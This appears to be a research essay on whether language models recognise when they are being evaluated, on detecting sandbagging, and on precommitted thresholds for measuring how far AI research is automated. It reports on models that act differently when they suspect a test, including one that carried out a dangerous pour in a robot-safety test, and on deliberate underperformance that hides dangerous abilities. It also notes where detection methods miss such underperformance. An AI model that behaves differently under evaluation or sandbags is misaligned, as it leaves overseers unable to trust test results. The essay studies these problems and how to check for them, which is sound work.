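A model may behave differently if it recognizes it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main closed-model companies did best.

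This measures whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they notice it unprompted. The scores depend partly on writing style. Every model that judged the records rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model wrote a record explained about 11% of the variation in ratings.

Models can recognize a test without mentioning it. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems, but in under 1% of real conversations that users agreed to share. Because recognition varies from one prompt to the next, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies a model with a marker that labels each instance of it.

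Recognition changes behavior less consistently. *SayDo* (2026), which tests whether models controlling robots act safely, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of cases where it suspected a test and 39% of cases where it did not. But in one case the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be right, then carried out a dangerous pour anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews similarly mixed evidence. One study found that models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did, yet an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

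Most of this work concerns safe behavior. The order of automation depends on skill, and the main worry in measuring skill is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. A model has a more obvious reason to hide dangerous abilities than to hide bookkeeping skills, so sandbagging would probably make research and cyber skills look further behind than they are.

Evaluators have few ways to detect a model that deliberately underperforms. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) describes a method that psychologists use on patients who may be faking memory loss. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing gets about 25 right and has less than a 1% chance of getting 14 or fewer. A score that low therefore suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favor particular answer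 positions instead of avoiding correct answers. The method would also miss a model that hid a skill by scoring 60% instead of 80%, because 60% is well above chance.

Published results so far show little sign of large-scale sandbagging in these domains. A model that takes over AISI's hardest network on every attempt isn't underperforming much on that test. OpenAI's agents also do worse on real research requests than on benchmarks, which is the opposite of what we would see if they underperformed only on tests. The best check would be to give a model the same research, cyber and office tasks twice, once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work.

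### Companies with something at stake

Anthropic has committed to costly security measures if it crosses its threshold for accelerated progress, so it had a reason to report a speedup below 2x, as it did publicly in August.

The stock offering created other incentives. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the November sale could raise up to $64.4 billion for Anthropic and its existing shareholders. On the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company plays down the dangers. Investors who accept that plan would welcome evidence of fast progress.

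Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in its latest filing that it has crossed its threshold, after earlier saying it "may imminently" do so. The new statement deserves more weight than the August figure because it brings obligations and because companies can be sued over false statements to investors. But it also supports the business plan, so it isn't purely an admission against interest. NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports a clearer admission, a warning in the filing that some models behaved differently when they seemed to recognize an evaluation. That makes the company's test results less convincing to buyers.

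### Thresholds set in advance

A figure such as "Claude leads 26% of research" rarely settles an argument, because nobody said beforehand what 10%, 26% or 60% would mean. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) ask "what value of metrics indicates excessive risk?" and note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what level its automation metrics would trigger limits.

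Their own proposal is an example of a precommitted rule, which sets the test, the passing standard and the consequence before anyone knows the result. An independent auditor picks a piece of AI research and asks the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, the company pauses that work and any release that depends on it until they can.

Bodkin and colleagues also calculate how many audits are needed. If a share *f* of projects would fail, the chance of catching at least one in *n* random audits is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Catching a failure 99% of the time takes 17 audits if *f* is 25% and 90 if *f* is 5%. The same formula applies to small experiments. If agents could answer a quarter of open-ended research questions well enough for expert reviewers, an experiment with two questions would still have no successes 56% of the time. The rejection of both papers in the Princeton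 experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often agents succeed.

Anthropic set its threshold of 2 in advance, but whether the company had crossed it still depended on the method and the baseline. Whoever sets a threshold should also specify the data, baseline and calculation in advance.

Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, one of whom objected that the more concrete a red line is, the less it has to do with the abstract danger. This is a fair criticism of any single threshold. Using several thresholds, and treating results that fall between them as inconclusive, reduces the problem.

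### Observations that would separate the hypotheses

The dates should be early enough to be useful. According to thezvi, Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's index has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The levels below are proposals. "Freelance score" means the second-best company's result on the Remote Labor Index, with a fixed budget of $150 per project. Using the second-best result keeps one exceptional model from deciding the outcome.

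| Observation | Date | Research and cyber first | Arrival together | Broad automation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in OpenAI's odds of success on research tasks of 4 to 8 hours, divided by growth in its odds on freelance projects | June 2027 | Above 3 | 0.5 to 2 | Below 0.33 |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on 2-to-4-hour tasks from finance, legal and support staff, compared with research staff | June 2027 | At least 20 points lower | Within 10 points | At least 20 points higher |
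| Agents' answers to 20 unpublished research questions, judged by experts who don't know who wrote them | December 2027 | At least 10 accepted, freelance score below 50% | At least 10 accepted, freelance score above 80% | At most 4 accepted, freelance score above 80% |
| 20 attacks on an AISI network with people defending it | December 2027 | At least 10 succeed, freelance score below 50% | At least 10 succeed, freelance score above 80% | At most 4 succeed, freelance score above 80% |
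| Effective number of occupational groups losing jobs, counting only workers over 30 | Data to December 2027 | At most 3 | No clear prediction so soon | At least 8, while agents fail most 4-to-8-hour research tasks |

In the first row, success rates start at 35% on research tasks and 20.8% on freelance projects. If they rose to 70% and 51%, the odds of success would grow by factors of 4.3 and 4.0. The ratio of those factors is 1.1, which would favor the two capabilities arriving together. If freelance success reached only 27%, the ratio would be 3.1, which would favor research arriving first. With 240 projects, chance alone could change the freelance growth factor by about 1.5 times in either direction, so a ratio of 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison works only if OpenAI keeps publishing its research figures and keeps the mix of tasks fixed.

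Twenty research questions are enough to separate weak agents from strong ones. Agents that satisfy reviewers a quarter of the time would get at least 10 acceptances in about 1% of 20-question experiments, while agents that succeed 60% of the time would do so in about 87%. The experiment would cost far more than the two-question version, but the reviewers could be researchers who already have unpublished answers to compare.

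The research and cyber rows use the same freelance score, so an error in that score would distort both. They should count as two separate signals only if a different test of office work, such as GDPval with less detailed requests, gives the same result.
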